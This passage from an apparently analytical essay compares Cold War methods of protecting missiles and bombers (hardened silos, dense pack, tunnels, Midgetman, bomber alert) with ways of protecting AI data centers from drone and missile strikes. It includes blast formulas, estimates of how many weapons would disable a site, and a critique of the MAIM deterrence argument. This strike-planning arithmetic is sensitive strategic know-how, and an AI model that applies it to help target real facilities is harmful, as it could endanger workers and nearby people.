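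Keeping the location secret would also be harder for developers than the Air Force expected it to be for missiles. Engineers, landlords, utilities and chip suppliers may know something about where a run is, and companies like to announce their largest sites to investors. The location of Stargate UAE was not public until an Iranian video threatened the site. An intruder in a company's network might read the job schedule, which would reveal the run's location more reliably than a magnetic sensor at a shelter fence would reveal a missile. A developer could restore some uncertainty by moving the run at irregular intervals, but an intruder still in the network would learn the new location too.

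## Hardening and close spacing

When an enemy knows where a missile is, the defender can still try to build a base that can survive an attack. American planners looked at harder silos, silos packed so tightly that attacking warheads would destroy one another, and tunnels hundreds of meters underground. Each has a rough equivalent for data centers. The main difference is that a missile needs little from outside until launch, while a data center needs power and cooling the whole time it runs.

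### Why better aim beats thicker concrete

Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, sets out the approximation that Cold War analysts used for a nuclear explosion at ground level:

P = 3,300 × (Y/r³) + 192 × √(Y/r³)

P is the peak overpressure (the pressure above that of normal air) in psi, Y is the yield, or explosive power, in megatons, and r is the distance from the explosion in thousands of feet. Close to the explosion, the first term accounts for nearly all the pressure, so halving the distance raises the pressure almost eightfold. A silo must therefore be made almost eight times as hard to halve the distance at which a warhead can destroy it.

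The table applies this to a 550-kiloton warhead, the size on the most accurate Soviet missiles of the early 1980s, and assumes that the warhead works:

| Silo hardness | Warhead must land within | Chance of destroying the silo, CEP 250 m | CEP 183 m | CEP 125 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 psi | 300 m | 63% | 84% | 98% |
| 5,000 psi | 220 m | 42% | 63% | 88% |
| 15,000 psi | 150 m | 22% | 37% | 63% |

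Strengthening silos to withstand 5,000 psi, as Reagan proposed in 1981, would have cut the chance of a silo being destroyed from 63% to 42%. If the Soviet Union had then reduced its missiles' CEP from 250 to 183 meters, the chance would have returned to 63%. If the CEP had halved to 125 meters, silos would have needed to withstand about 15,000 psi to keep the chance at 63%.

Hardening was also expensive. In 1981, Medalia reported an Air Force estimate that strengthening and adapting 18 Titan silos would cost $6.2 billion, including supporting facilities, and 36 silos $7.8 billion, or about $89 million for each additional silo. Harold Brown predicted that by the late 1980s a warhead could land in the middle of a silo's cover, where no practical amount of hardening would help. The US Department of Defense had already rejected an older design, a 3,000-psi silo drilled into granite, because improving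 accuracy would defeat it.

Snyder points out that overpressure is only a convenient stand-in for what destroys a missile. Much of the danger comes from ground motion, which shakes the missile inside its silo. Pressure also does more harm the longer it lasts, and it lasts longer from a larger warhead, so a silo might survive 1,000 psi from a 500-kiloton warhead but not from a one-megaton warhead. Soil and groundwater differ between silos. The formula is therefore better for comparing options than for predicting whether a particular silo would survive.

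Accuracy has since improved so much that an attacker may no longer need nuclear weapons. Snyder calculated that American Tomahawk and JASSM cruise missiles, which can dig into the ground before exploding, would typically have well over a 90% chance of disabling a silo-based missile. Their disclosed CEP is under 3 meters. At 3 meters, a weapon has a 90% chance of landing within 5.5 meters of its target. The Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing U.S. Options for the Future of the ICBM Force* also predicts that silos will become more vulnerable to precise conventional attack.

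### Dense pack

Reagan's plan of November 1982, officially called closely spaced basing, would have put 100 MX missiles in 100 new silos about 1,800 feet (550 meters) apart, compared with eight kilometers for Minuteman silos. The silos would have stood in a strip in Wyoming 14 miles long and one mile wide, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1983), or 1.5 miles wide, according to Time's *Dense Pack Gets Blasted*. In his announcement (Reagan Library, 1982), Reagan put the cost of the missiles and their base at about $26 billion, compared with $40 billion to $50 billion for earlier plans. The Air Force could have added more silos later and moved the missiles among them.

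The new silos were supposed to withstand about 5,000 psi from an explosion at ground level and up to 130,000 psi from one in the air above. If a Minuteman III silo withstands 2,000 psi, the standard formula implies that a warhead would have to land about 1.4 times as close to destroy a 5,000-psi silo. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it would have to land at least twice as close, which the formula does not support.

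The silos had to be close enough together for explosions to interfere with later warheads, but far enough apart that one warhead could not destroy two. By the same formula, a warhead of about one megaton exploding halfway between two silos would put 5,000 psi on both. This may be why Reagan reserved the option of adding silos if the Soviet Union built more powerful weapons.

The plan relied on fratricide, the destruction of incoming warheads by earlier explosions. Bunn and Tsipis describe what a second warhead would meet after a 550-kiloton explosion near the ground:

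| Time after the explosion | Conditions for a second warhead |
|---|---|
| 0.001 seconds | Radiation that can destroy a warhead up to 800 meters away |
| 0.05 seconds | A fireball with a radius of about 500 meters |
| 1 second | A shock wave 1,400 meters out, with winds of about 1,200 kilometers per hour |
| 10 seconds | Updrafts of about 600 kilometers per hour, lifting dust and debris |
| 1 minute | A cloud with a radius of 2.5 kilometers, still holding large particles |

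With silos 550 meters apart, a warhead aimed at one would fall within the lethal radiation from an explosion at the next. Debris is dangerous for longer than the radiation because warheads fall at about 7,000 meters per second. At that speed, hitting a pebble releases about six times the energy of the pebble's weight in TNT. A Defense Intelligence Agency panel concluded that the Soviet Union could not, in the foreseeable future, time powerful enough warheads precisely enough to keep them from destroying one another.

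Critics doubted that the Soviet Union would need such precision. They argued that it could explode many warheads at the same moment, although the radiation would cross the gap between silos almost instantly. It could also start at the southern end. Soviet missiles would come from the north, so later warheads could land short of the debris instead of flying through it.

The attacker could also attack slowly. A strip 14 miles long has room for about ten explosions 2.5 kilometers apart, so destroying 100 silos with one warhead each would take about ten waves. With ten minutes between waves, the attack would last an hour and a half. The United States could launch its remaining missiles between waves, unless the Soviet Union kept setting off explosions above the strip to stop them or debris damaged them on the way up. Dense pack might have given a president more time to decide, but it would not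 have protected missiles left in their silos through a long attack.

Nobody could settle the argument by experiment, because the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Bunn and Tsipis estimated a small effect for widely spaced Minuteman silos, while dense pack depended on a much larger one. A 1982 press report, *The Battle Over the MX*, said the plan was controversial because no one was sure it would work.

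The Joint Chiefs of Staff were also divided over dense pack. Their chairman, General John Vessey, told a Senate committee that three of the five chiefs did not support it. Time reported that the heads of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps wanted more technical evidence that it could survive a first strike, while Vessey and the Air Force chief favored going ahead.

The House had already refused the $988 million for MX production, with fifty Republicans voting against Reagan. The vote fell on the anniversary of Pearl Harbor, and during the debate members compared the closely spaced missiles to the American planes lined up there in 1941, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public*. Reagan complained that his opponents had turned a vote on producing the missile into one on where to put it. He was willing to consider other bases, though, and the basing question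 went to the Scowcroft Commission.

### Missiles under rock

Enough rock can protect a missile even from a direct hit, so deep burial does not depend on fratricide. In the Defense Department's "citadel" design, missiles would sit in tunnels 2,000 to 2,500 feet below the tops of sandstone mesas. Another design, the "sandy silo," put each missile in a steel capsule at the bottom of a sand-filled shaft about 2,000 feet deep. After an attack, pressurized water would loosen the sand and let the capsule float to the surface. The department thought the sandy silo had a high probability of surviving a five-megaton explosion directly overhead.

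The difficulty was getting the missiles out. An attacker could seal any exits, and if the tunnels had none, boring machines stored inside would have to dig a way out, which the department thought might take hours or months. OTA expected several days between a launch order and the launch. Antennas were also exposed, and without a nuclear test nobody could be sure that a capsule would rise through the rubble at the bottom of a crater. A 25-foot tunnel in hard rock would also cost $20 million to $40 million per mile in 1980 dollars.

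### Blast walls and spare equipment

The weapons that have hit data centers are far smaller than nuclear warheads. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of its power, so for a 50-kilogram warhead, a plausible size for an attack drone, that distance is about 1/220 of what it is for a 550-kiloton one. Scaling down the Bunn and Tsipis figures gives about 40 psi at six meters and 5 psi at 22 meters. Ordinary walls can fail at a few psi, although a small explosion does less damage at a given pressure because the pressure lasts for much less time. Engineers can build reinforced concrete walls that stop the blast and fragments from a near miss.

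Such walls are most useful if they force the attacker to switch from drones to cruise missiles, which cost 40 times as much at the prices assumed earlier. An attacker who has cruise missiles will still defeat the walls, because a data hall will never be as strong as the silos in Snyder's calculations.

The equipment outside the halls is harder to protect. Cooling towers and air-cooled chillers need a constant flow of air, so an operator cannot seal them in concrete. A steel mesh lets the air through and may make a drone explode several meters short. Snyder mentions cages and wires as a way to make a direct hit on a silo cover harder. Walls can shield transformers but must leave them room to shed heat.

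The alternative is to install spare equipment. Suppose a gigawatt campus needs eight separate blocks of power and cooling equipment, at an assumed $500 million each, and the developer adds two spares for $1 billion. An attacker then has to knock out three blocks instead of one, which takes about 52 weapons instead of 22 if each weapon has a 10% chance of success. The extra 30 weapons cost $60 million as cruise missiles or $1.5 million as drones. The cost-exchange ratio is about 17 for cruise missiles and 670 for drones, compared with 70 and 2,700 for adding separate sites. The attacker still has the advantage, but operators need some spares anyway for ordinary breakdowns.

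The blocks also have to be independent. In March 2026 firefighters cut both the outside power and the generators at an AWS site, so spare equipment on the same circuits would not have helped.

### Why dense pack does not transfer

Packing data halls close together does not make attacking drones or missiles destroy one another. By the same scaling, a 50-kilogram warhead makes a fireball a few meters across, with no dangerous radiation or kilometers-wide cloud, so another drone can follow seconds later. Smoke may confuse camera-guided weapons but not satellite-guided ones.

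A compact campus also makes the attack simpler. The UAE's original five-gigawatt campus would have covered less ground than the dense pack strip. One hit on a shared substation can stop every hall that depends on it, and a weapon that misses one building may strike its neighbor. Close spacing does help the defense, because a single group of interceptors and jammers can protect the whole campus.

### Putting the chips underground

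Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centers in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers, as The Straits Times notes. The Lefdal data center in Norway, for example, is in a former mine and is cooled with water from the fjord beside it. Its owners planned for up to about 200 megawatts. Most underground data centers are far smaller than the largest AI campuses.

The following estimates show what a gigawatt of computing would need underground:

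| Requirement | Approximate amount | In practical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Floor space for 10,000 racks and supporting equipment | 100,000 square meters | 5 kilometers of tunnel, 20 meters wide |
| Air, if it alone removes the heat and warms by 15°C | 58,000 cubic meters per second | About 125 tunnels of 25 feet for intake, and as many for exhaust |
| Water, if it removes the heat and warms by 10°C | 24 cubic meters per second | Ten one-meter pipes in and ten out |
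| Storage to absorb one hour of heat, with water warming by 30°C | 29,000 cubic meters | Eleven or twelve Olympic swimming pools |
| Diesel for one day on generators | 6,000 cubic meters | About 200 tanker trucks |

Air cooling alone is impractical, but water can carry the heat out through a few pipes. Cooling towers can then release it, but they stand in the open, where an attacker can destroy them. A site beside a fjord, a large river or the sea can instead release the heat into that water, as many power stations do, with the intake below the surface. The mountains the UAE is considering are near the coast, but the sea there is very warm in summer, which makes cooling harder.

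The power supply is harder to hide. An operator can bury the substation and the last few kilometers of cable, but the overhead lines and power plants that supply a gigawatt remain exposed. Without constant fuel deliveries, generators could run the site for days at most, and they need air and give off heat of their own.

A buried data center therefore has the same weakness as the citadel, whose missiles might have survived behind blocked exits. This may be tolerable for a data center, though, because a training run that stops for a month can resume from its last checkpoint, while a missile that takes days to launch may be useless. If the strike destroys only the equipment outside, the developer keeps its chips, which are probably the most expensive part of the site. Crews can often repair a power line in days, and a spare transformer kept in the tunnel would avoid the long wait for a new one.

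In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction partly by arguing that leading data centers are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. The argument from size is weak. Scaling up the 1980 tunnel price to 5 kilometers of halls 20 meters wide and 8 meters high gives $1 billion to $2 billion in today's money, or about 3% to 6% of the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE. That covers only the digging, but it suggests that excavation costs would not stop a determined government.

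Heat is a better argument, though its strength depends on the location. A site in a dry inland area would need a large, visible cooling plant, while one beside deep, cold water might need little more than pipes. Time may be the strongest argument. Crews would probably need years to remove about 800,000 cubic meters of rock before they could install most of the equipment, while the fastest surface campus has a 12-month target. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that protecting a project against sabotage would slow it down and make it less competitive.

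Their claim therefore holds for the next few years and for most developers. After that, a rival could still interrupt a buried training run by attacking its power supply or cooling. But the attack might delay the run by only weeks or months, whereas a strike on a surface campus could destroy the chips. Deterrence would therefore be weaker against a government willing to dig, whether or not the digging alarmed its rivals.

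## Small and mobile missiles

Silos and tunnels protect a missile whose position the enemy knows. American planners in the 1980s also looked for ways to make each missile a less valuable target and to keep it moving. The Small ICBM, nicknamed Midgetman, was meant to do both. The Scowcroft Commission proposed it in 1983, and the Air Force planned to put 500 on armored trucks.

### Why Midgetman carried one warhead

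A ten-warhead missile in a silo was a tempting target because an attacker could probably destroy all ten warheads with two of its own. Using two warheads against a single-warhead missile could destroy only one. Even an attacker with perfect weapons, needing only one warhead per silo, would destroy only as many warheads as it used.

The drawback is that every warhead needs its own booster, guidance system and launcher. In 1980 the US Department of Defense reviewed an earlier design, also called Midgetman, that would have put 3,000 to 4,000 single-warhead missiles in silos about a mile apart. That plan would have cost more than hiding the MX among 4,600 shelters, and it would have exceeded the launcher limit that American and Soviet negotiators had agreed on.

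The later Midgetman weighed 37,000 pounds, according to GAO's *ICBM Modernization*, about a fifth as much as the MX. It could ride on an off-road vehicle. Its launcher was a tractor and a low trailer that could dig its edges into the soil, so that a blast wave would pass over it. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Modernizing U.S. Strategic Offensive Forces* (1987), press reports put the blast pressure the launcher could withstand at about 30 psi. A silo could withstand 2,000 psi, so the launcher's safety depended on the enemy not knowing where it was.

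The Air Force planned to park the launchers on three Minuteman bases in peacetime, which saved money and kept them off other people's land. If satellites detected a Soviet launch, crews would drive them away in random directions. An earlier plan would have scattered the launchers at random over about 4,000 square miles of the Southwest, even in peacetime.

### How many warheads a moving target costs

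An attacker who knows where a launcher started, but not which way it went, has to cover every place it could have reached. This is a barrage attack. If the launcher travels at speed v for time t, it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of π(vt)². Dividing by a, the area in which one warhead destroys a launcher, gives the number of warheads needed:

W = π(vt)² / a

The Congressional Budget Office's *Modernizing U.S. Strategic Offensive Forces* (1983) gives worked examples that can be used to estimate a. In one, 4,000 half-megaton warheads destroy 40% of the 20-psi launchers scattered over an area about the size of Oklahoma, which works out to 6.6 square miles per warhead. A second example, with 37-psi launchers, gives 3.4 square miles. For a 30-psi launcher, a is therefore about 4 square miles. For an ordinary heavy truck that fails at 5 psi, it is about 30 square miles, judging by how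 much more land the Defense Department thought softer vehicles would need.

The table assumes that a launcher drives at 30 miles per hour in any direction and has the surrounding land to itself:

| Time on the move | Area it could have reached (square miles) | Warheads needed, 30-psi launcher | Warheads needed, 5-psi truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 79 | 20 | 3 |
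| 15 minutes | 177 | 44 | 6 |
| 25 minutes | 491 | 123 | 16 |

Making the launcher six times as hard means the attacker needs an attack about seven times as large to destroy it, while giving it five times as long to drive means the attack must be 25 times as large. Small delays in leaving can therefore make the launcher much easier to destroy. If a crew needs five minutes to get moving, it can drive for 25 minutes before a missile from the Soviet Union arrives, but for only five before a submarine-launched missile with a ten-minute flight time does.

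Moving faster enlarges the area a missile could be in, just as having more time does. One of the Defense Department's thirty designs put missiles on hovercraft that could leave 20 bases at 80 miles per hour. Each could travel 40 miles in half an hour, so the formula gives a total area of about 100,000 square miles, close to the 90,000 the department used. The hovercraft would have raised a lot of dust, and crews would first have had to clear fences and fill gullies.

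The formula overstates the protection of a large force because the circles overlap. Minuteman silos stand about five miles apart, so the circles around launchers parked at neighboring silos begin to overlap once each launcher can drive more than 2.5 miles. In 25 minutes, 500 launchers could disperse over 245,000 square miles if their circles did not overlap. The 1987 Congressional Budget Office study gives a total of a little over 20,000 square miles, or 40 per launcher. At 4 square miles per warhead, covering that whole area would take about 5,000 warheads, or ten for each missile destroyed. A chart in the study also shows a figure of 34 warheads per missile, probably for a wider dispersal area.

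Better accuracy had made even harder silos vulnerable, but it barely helps a barrage, because the area a barrage covers depends on the total explosive power of the attack. There was a real risk that the Soviet Union would overcome mobility by building more or larger weapons. In another study, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that close to half of the 500 missiles would survive an attack by the Soviet forces expected under SALT-type limits, but that fewer than 15% might survive by 1996 if the Soviet Union enlarged its forces. The cheapest remedy was to spread the launchers over more land.

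### What Midgetman would have cost

Five hundred missiles would have cost about $44 billion over their lifetime, in 1982 dollars, according to GAO's *Status Of The Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Program*. They would have needed about 20,000 people, or 40 per warhead, and up to 28,000 square miles of land.

The Air Force was also planning to put 50 MX missiles on trains, which would carry the same 500 warheads. Trains were cheaper but needed about six hours to disperse as well as the trucks could in half an hour. The Congressional Budget Office compared 15-year costs in 1988 dollars:

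| | Midgetman | MX on trains |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $37.4 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Yearly operation | $580 million | $230 million |
| Cost per surviving warhead, force already dispersed | $114 million | $30 million |
| Cost per surviving warhead, surprise attack | $189 million | About $600 million |

The last row uses assumed survival rates in a surprise attack of 60% for the Midgetman force and 5% for the trains. Midgetman was therefore worth its price only to someone who thought a surprise attack was likely enough to plan for. Submarines at sea and bombers on alert already protected the United States against one.

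In 1991 GAO's *ICBM Modernization* reported that the Defense Department was reconsidering its plan to deploy the missile in 1997 because the threat had shrunk and mobile missiles were expensive. The end of the Cold War led President Bush to cancel it in January 1992, after the missile had flown but before any entered service.

### Soviet trucks and trains

The Soviet Union already had both kinds of mobile missile by then. The SS-25, whose Soviet name was Topol, entered service in 1985. It carried one warhead, rode on a seven-axle truck and weighed about 45 metric tons, nearly three times as much as Midgetman. By 1991 there were nearly 300. A regiment had nine launchers, which it kept in garages with sliding roofs so that crews could fire without leaving the garrison. Some launchers went out on patrol, usually to forest sites that surveyors had prepared, along with vehicles for command, communications,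 guards and supplies.

The SS-24 carried ten warheads and weighed more than 100 metric tons. The Soviet Union put 56 in silos and 36 on twelve trains. Each train had three launchers in cars that looked like refrigerator cars, along with several locomotives, command cars and living quarters. It could stay away from its garrison for weeks. A train was a far more valuable target than an SS-25, since it carried 30 warheads. Mikhail Gorbachev ordered the trains to stay in their garrisons in October 1991, and Russia scrapped the last of them in the 2000s.

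The Soviet Union did not publish the cost of either system. The American estimate of 40 people per truck-mounted missile gives some idea of the burden, although Soviet conscripts cost much less than American airmen.

The Soviet Union could use mobile missiles sooner largely because the state controlled the land, the railways and what the public heard about the missiles. The US Department of Defense listed the American obstacles in 1980. Off-road launchers hardened to 20 psi would need 90,000 square miles closed to the public, while less hardened ones would need more than 400,000, an area larger than Texas and New Mexico together. Patrols on public highways would expose drivers and nearby residents to nuclear convoys, and traffic jams might trap the convoys when they needed to move. On commercial railways, civilian crews and dispatchers would know where the trains were, and saboteurs could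 reach them. The department called the safety problem insurmountable. Soviet planners faced the same physical dangers, but residents and local officials had little power to object.

The Soviet Union also had more reason to accept the dangers of mobile missiles, because it kept most of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States had most of its warheads on submarines and bombers. Soviet troops had operated the SS-20, a shorter-range missile on a truck similar to the SS-25's, since the late 1970s, and engineers drew on it for the SS-25.

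### Finding mobile launchers

An attacker who can watch a launcher needs to cover only the places it could have reached since the last sighting, rather than everywhere it might have gone since leaving its base. The t in the barrage formula becomes the age of the attacker's information plus the flight time of its missiles. In 1983 the Congressional Budget Office analyzed a case in which 4,000 Soviet warheads were used against 1,000 launchers of 20-psi hardness, moving at five knots. Without any sightings, 600 launchers would survive, so the Soviets would use ten warheads for each launcher destroyed.

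If the Soviet Union detects half of the launchers and its warheads arrive 30 minutes later, each detected launcher could be anywhere within 2.9 miles of where it was seen, and covering that area takes about four warheads. The attack can destroy all 500 detected launchers with 2,000 warheads and use the rest on the others, leaving about 370 launchers intact. If retargeting takes another 15 minutes, each detected launcher requires about nine warheads, and the sightings barely help the attacker. If it takes another 30 minutes, each requires 16, which is worse than a blind barrage. The protection from mobility therefore depends on how old the enemy's information is when its warheads arrive.

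The 1991 Gulf War tested this with conventional weapons. Iraq fired nearly 90 modified Scud missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia, from trucks and trailers that crews hid in the desert by day and brought out at night. American and allied aircraft flew well over a thousand strikes against the launchers and their possible hiding places. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces reported destroying others. But the US Air Force's postwar survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. Many of the reported kills were probably decoys or ordinary trucks.

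Aircrews saw the flash of a launch on 42 occasions, but found a target well enough to drop bombs on only eight. The Iraqis could drive away within minutes of firing. Launchers fire less often when they spend their time hiding, and the hunt did appear to slow Iraq's launches somewhat. Iraq fired about five missiles a day in the first week and fewer later, although the rate rose again toward the end of the war.

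Sensors have improved greatly since then. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argued in 2017 that radar satellites, drones and faster data processing were making it harder to protect nuclear forces by hiding them. Radar works at night and through clouds, and adding satellites shortens the gaps between images. Their argument applies best to a small country with few roads, such as North Korea, where drones flying near the border can fill those gaps.

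Critics have answered that an observer has to follow almost every launcher at once, despite tunnels, forests, decoys and jamming. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others. On average ten would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 3 in 100,000. Ten surviving nuclear missiles may be enough to deter an attack. The calculation would overstate the defender's chances if one breakthrough, such as access to the defender's communications, exposed all the launchers together.

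Evidence from recent wars is mixed. In June 2025 Israel claimed to have disabled about half of Iran's missile launchers in less than two weeks, a much better result than in 1991. But Israeli aircraft and drones could fly over western Iran almost freely, and Iran was still firing on the last day of the war. Iranian missiles also reportedly hit Bahrain a month after the 2026 war began, although Iran may have launched them from underground bases. Flying drones over Russia or China would be much harder. Better sensors have made mobile launchers easier to hunt, but there is still little evidence that an attacker could find all of a large country's launchers at once.

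### Smaller training sites

By analogy with single-warhead missiles, developers could split a training campus into sites too small to be worth attacking. At the prices used earlier, a megawatt of computing costs $30 million, and a salvo of 22 cruise missiles, each with a 10% chance of stopping a site, costs $44 million. The salvo would therefore cost at least as much as the target only if the site were about 1.5 megawatts or smaller. A drone salvo costs $1.1 million, which lowers the break-even size to 37 kilowatts, about a third of one AI rack.

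Even the 1.5-megawatt site probably favors the defender too much, because a small site would have thinner defenses and fewer spare parts, so the attacker would need fewer missiles. If each missile had a 50% chance of success, the salvo would cost $8 million, and the site would have to be smaller than 0.3 megawatts.

Small sites could still exhaust an attacker's stock of weapons. If a gigawatt were spread over about 680 sites of 1.5 megawatts, an attacker would need about 15,000 cruise missiles to stop them all, far more than any country is likely to spare. The same number of drones would cost only about $750 million, but launching them would take up to three months at the rate Russia reached in some months of 2025, when it launched more than 5,000 long-range drones a month at Ukraine. However, an attacker would rarely need to stop every site and could target the most important ones.

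The cost of running so many sites is a heavier burden. At only $10 million each for land, building, power connection and fiber, the sites would cost $6.8 billion, almost a quarter of the price of the computing. A thin round-the-clock staff of ten technicians per site would require 6,800 people. Midgetman had the same staffing problem, with 40 people for every warhead.

One small site is easier to power than a campus. Local distribution lines can often supply 1.5 megawatts, about as much as a small factory uses, without the large transformers that take years to arrive. But finding 680 places with spare capacity means dealing with many landlords and utilities, and sites that share a substation would lose power together if it failed. Each 77-megawatt site in the earlier 16-site plan would still need its own substation.

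A surviving Midgetman could also carry out its mission alone, but a single 1.5-megawatt site could not finish a frontier training run. With the same computing per megawatt as Colossus 2, the site would hold about 1,800 H100-equivalents, compared with almost 1.5 million at Colossus 2. The small sites would be useful for training only while they could work together.

### Data centers in containers

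Companies already sell data centers that fit in shipping containers. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Armada, a San Francisco company, had supplied one of its Galleon units to the US Navy, which used it aboard a warship. Armada's chief executive, Dan Wright, wants the military to stockpile "AI in a box" at strategic locations around the world. Armada says its software can warn of an approaching drone, send a copy of the data to another unit and wipe the data on board. The Navy has tested the units in exercises but not under attack.

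A 40-foot container can hold about ten AI racks, which would draw about one megawatt in total at 100 kilowatts each. Armada's largest modular data center, the Leviathan, announced in 2025, is in the same class. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 1,250 containers, plus vehicles for generators, cooling and fuel.

Moving a container would protect it very well from explosions. A 50-kilogram drone warhead produces 5 psi within about 22 meters. If a truck that fails at that pressure drives for ten minutes at 30 miles per hour, an attacker who had not seen where it went would need about 130,000 drones to cover everywhere it could be. Three half-megaton nuclear warheads would cover the same area. Drones are also slow. One flying 1,000 kilometers at 180 kilometers per hour takes five and a half hours, so a container that had moved a few hundred meters in that time would be safe from a drone aimed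 at fixed coordinates. To hit it, an attacker would need a scout near the target or a drone that a pilot could steer at the end of its flight.

A data center is harder to hide than a missile launcher because it is useful only when it runs, while a launcher can sit switched off under a tree for weeks. A one-megawatt container gives off a megawatt of heat. If it were cooled only by air that warms by 15°C, its fans would have to move about 58 cubic meters per second, and the warm exhaust would stand out in infrared images at night. Cooling with a nearby river or lake would hide the heat better, but the container would have to stay near the water.

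The container's power supply would either limit where it could go or reveal its location. Plugging into the grid would limit it to places with a suitable connection, which an enemy could list and watch. A diesel generator would burn about six cubic meters of fuel a day, so a tanker truck would have to visit about every five days. A fleet of 1,250 containers would need about 250 tanker loads a day, and an enemy who followed the tankers would find the containers.

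Moving a container also interrupts its work. If a crew took four hours to disconnect it, drive it to another site and restart it, one move a day would take up a sixth of its computing time. The loss could be larger for training, where one missing container may hold up the others.

Mobile containers therefore suit jobs that need only a few racks, such as running a trained model for a military headquarters or a government that has lost its cloud service. Training a frontier model on them would mean moving a gigawatt's worth of generators, fuel and cooling equipment. A developer would probably gain more by storing containers of chips and trucking them to a surviving power connection after an attack. The stored chips would earn nothing in the meantime, and at $30 million per megawatt, few companies would leave many idle.

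## Bomber dispersal and moving work on warning

Midgetman crews would have driven away from their bases only after satellites detected an attack. American bomber crews had worked on the same principle since 1957. A parked bomber is easy to destroy, but after several minutes in the air it is beyond the reach of a warhead aimed at its base. Keeping a bomber ready to leave costs much less than keeping it in the air all the time, but it survives only if the warning comes in time and someone acts on it at once. This kind of protection can be called escape on warning. AI developers can use it too, but only for the parts of a training run that they can send over a cable.

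### How the Strategic Air Command protected its bombers

The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and later its ICBMs, operated for its first decade from bases it considered safe. RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, began studying the bases' weaknesses in 1951. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues compared bases by their distance from Soviet targets, from American supplies and from the places where a Soviet attack could begin. They also estimated how many bombers the United States would lose on the ground. They recommended keeping the bombers at home and using overseas airfields mainly for refueling.

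A follow-up, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), found that buying more bombers would not solve the problem. The bases were few and soft, the radar network had gaps, crews reacted slowly, and bombers that escaped would have had trouble finding fuel and weapons. RAND proposed about fifty measures to address all four weaknesses together, at a cost of $3.4 billion over six years, about 5% of planned U.S. spending on SAC and its defenses.

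Many of the measures were meant to gain time. With bases moved inland and the radar network extended south, Soviet bombers would have crossed the radar line an average of more than two hours before their bombs fell, up from 45 minutes. SAC would also have spread its aircraft over 55 home bases and prepared about 1,000 other airfields where they could land afterward. RAND thought fallout would close more of these airfields than craters would, so it wanted crews to choose where to land only after they knew which fields were contaminated.

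RAND accepted that a quick-reacting force would sometimes respond to false alarms. It recommended graded responses, with minor steps on weak evidence and major ones on strong evidence. Bombers could take off on an uncertain warning because they would turn back at a set point unless they received an order to continue.

Ballistic missiles made it much harder to get bombers away in time. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, warned that the defenses planned for the 1950s would be useless against a missile that arrived with essentially no warning. In 1956 RAND thought SAC could not count on even 15 minutes of warning, so it wanted concrete shelters for the bombers. It estimated that destroying 80% of the force would take 250 missiles if the bombers were unsheltered and 16,800 if they were in 200-psi shelters. But RAND assumed that half the missiles would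 miss by more than nine kilometers. Missiles soon became far more accurate, which would have made the shelters obsolete.

The Air Force relied on speed instead. According to Strategic Air Command's *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), ground alert began on October 1, 1957, with bombs loaded and crews close enough to take off within 15 minutes. SAC kept 11% of its bombers and tankers on alert that year, a third in 1960 and half from July 1961. The higher rate required 1.8 crews per aircraft.

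SAC also split its B-52 wings of 45 aircraft into wings of 15 at separate bases. This tripled the number of targets and shortened the takeoff queue at each. If a third of the aircraft were on alert and one took off every 30 seconds, the last of 15 alert bombers at a large base would leave seven minutes after the first. With five alert bombers at each smaller base, the last would leave two minutes after the first.

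### Bombers that stayed in the air

Some bombers did not depend on warning because they were already flying. In a 1959 test, one wing kept five B-52s in the air at all times for four months, on 24-hour flights supported by ten tankers. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the number of bombers in the air rose from 12 to 66, according to American Heritage.

These flights carried live hydrogen bombs, and two accidents did much to end them. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, killing seven airmen. Two of its four bombs hit the ground and their conventional explosives went off, scattering plutonium over farmland. In January 1968 another B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in all four of its bombs went off. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion. The Air Force stopped routine flights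 with nuclear weapons soon after the Thule crash, but it kept bombers on ground alert until September 28, 1991.

### The MX on aircraft

OTA considered the same choice between waiting on the ground and staying in the air when it studied putting the MX on aircraft:

| Version | Cost, in 1980 dollars | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 75 wide-bodied jets on ground alert, with two missiles each | About $40 billion | Needs prompt warning, and can stay up only 5 to 6 hours |
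| Ground alert, with up to 4,600 airfields for refueling | $10 billion to $30 billion more | The Soviet Union could add warheads to destroy the airfields |
| 75 aircraft in the air at all times | $80 billion to $100 billion | Cost |

Staying in the air would have cost at least twice as much as waiting on the ground. The Air Force would have had to buy about 125 aircraft to keep 75 flying, and fuel alone would have cost $3 billion a year.

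The cheaper version worked only if aircraft took off within minutes of an enemy launch. A missile from a submarine near the coast could reach an inland airfield within 15 minutes. OTA thought an aircraft could start its takeoff two to three minutes after the missile's launch, but only if the crew was already in the cockpit. If takeoff was slower, a large attack from close to the coast could destroy much of the force. Aircraft that got away were very safe for a while. After half an hour the fleet could be anywhere over about a million square miles, and explosions totaling 1,000 megatons would destroy only about an eighth of the aircraft.

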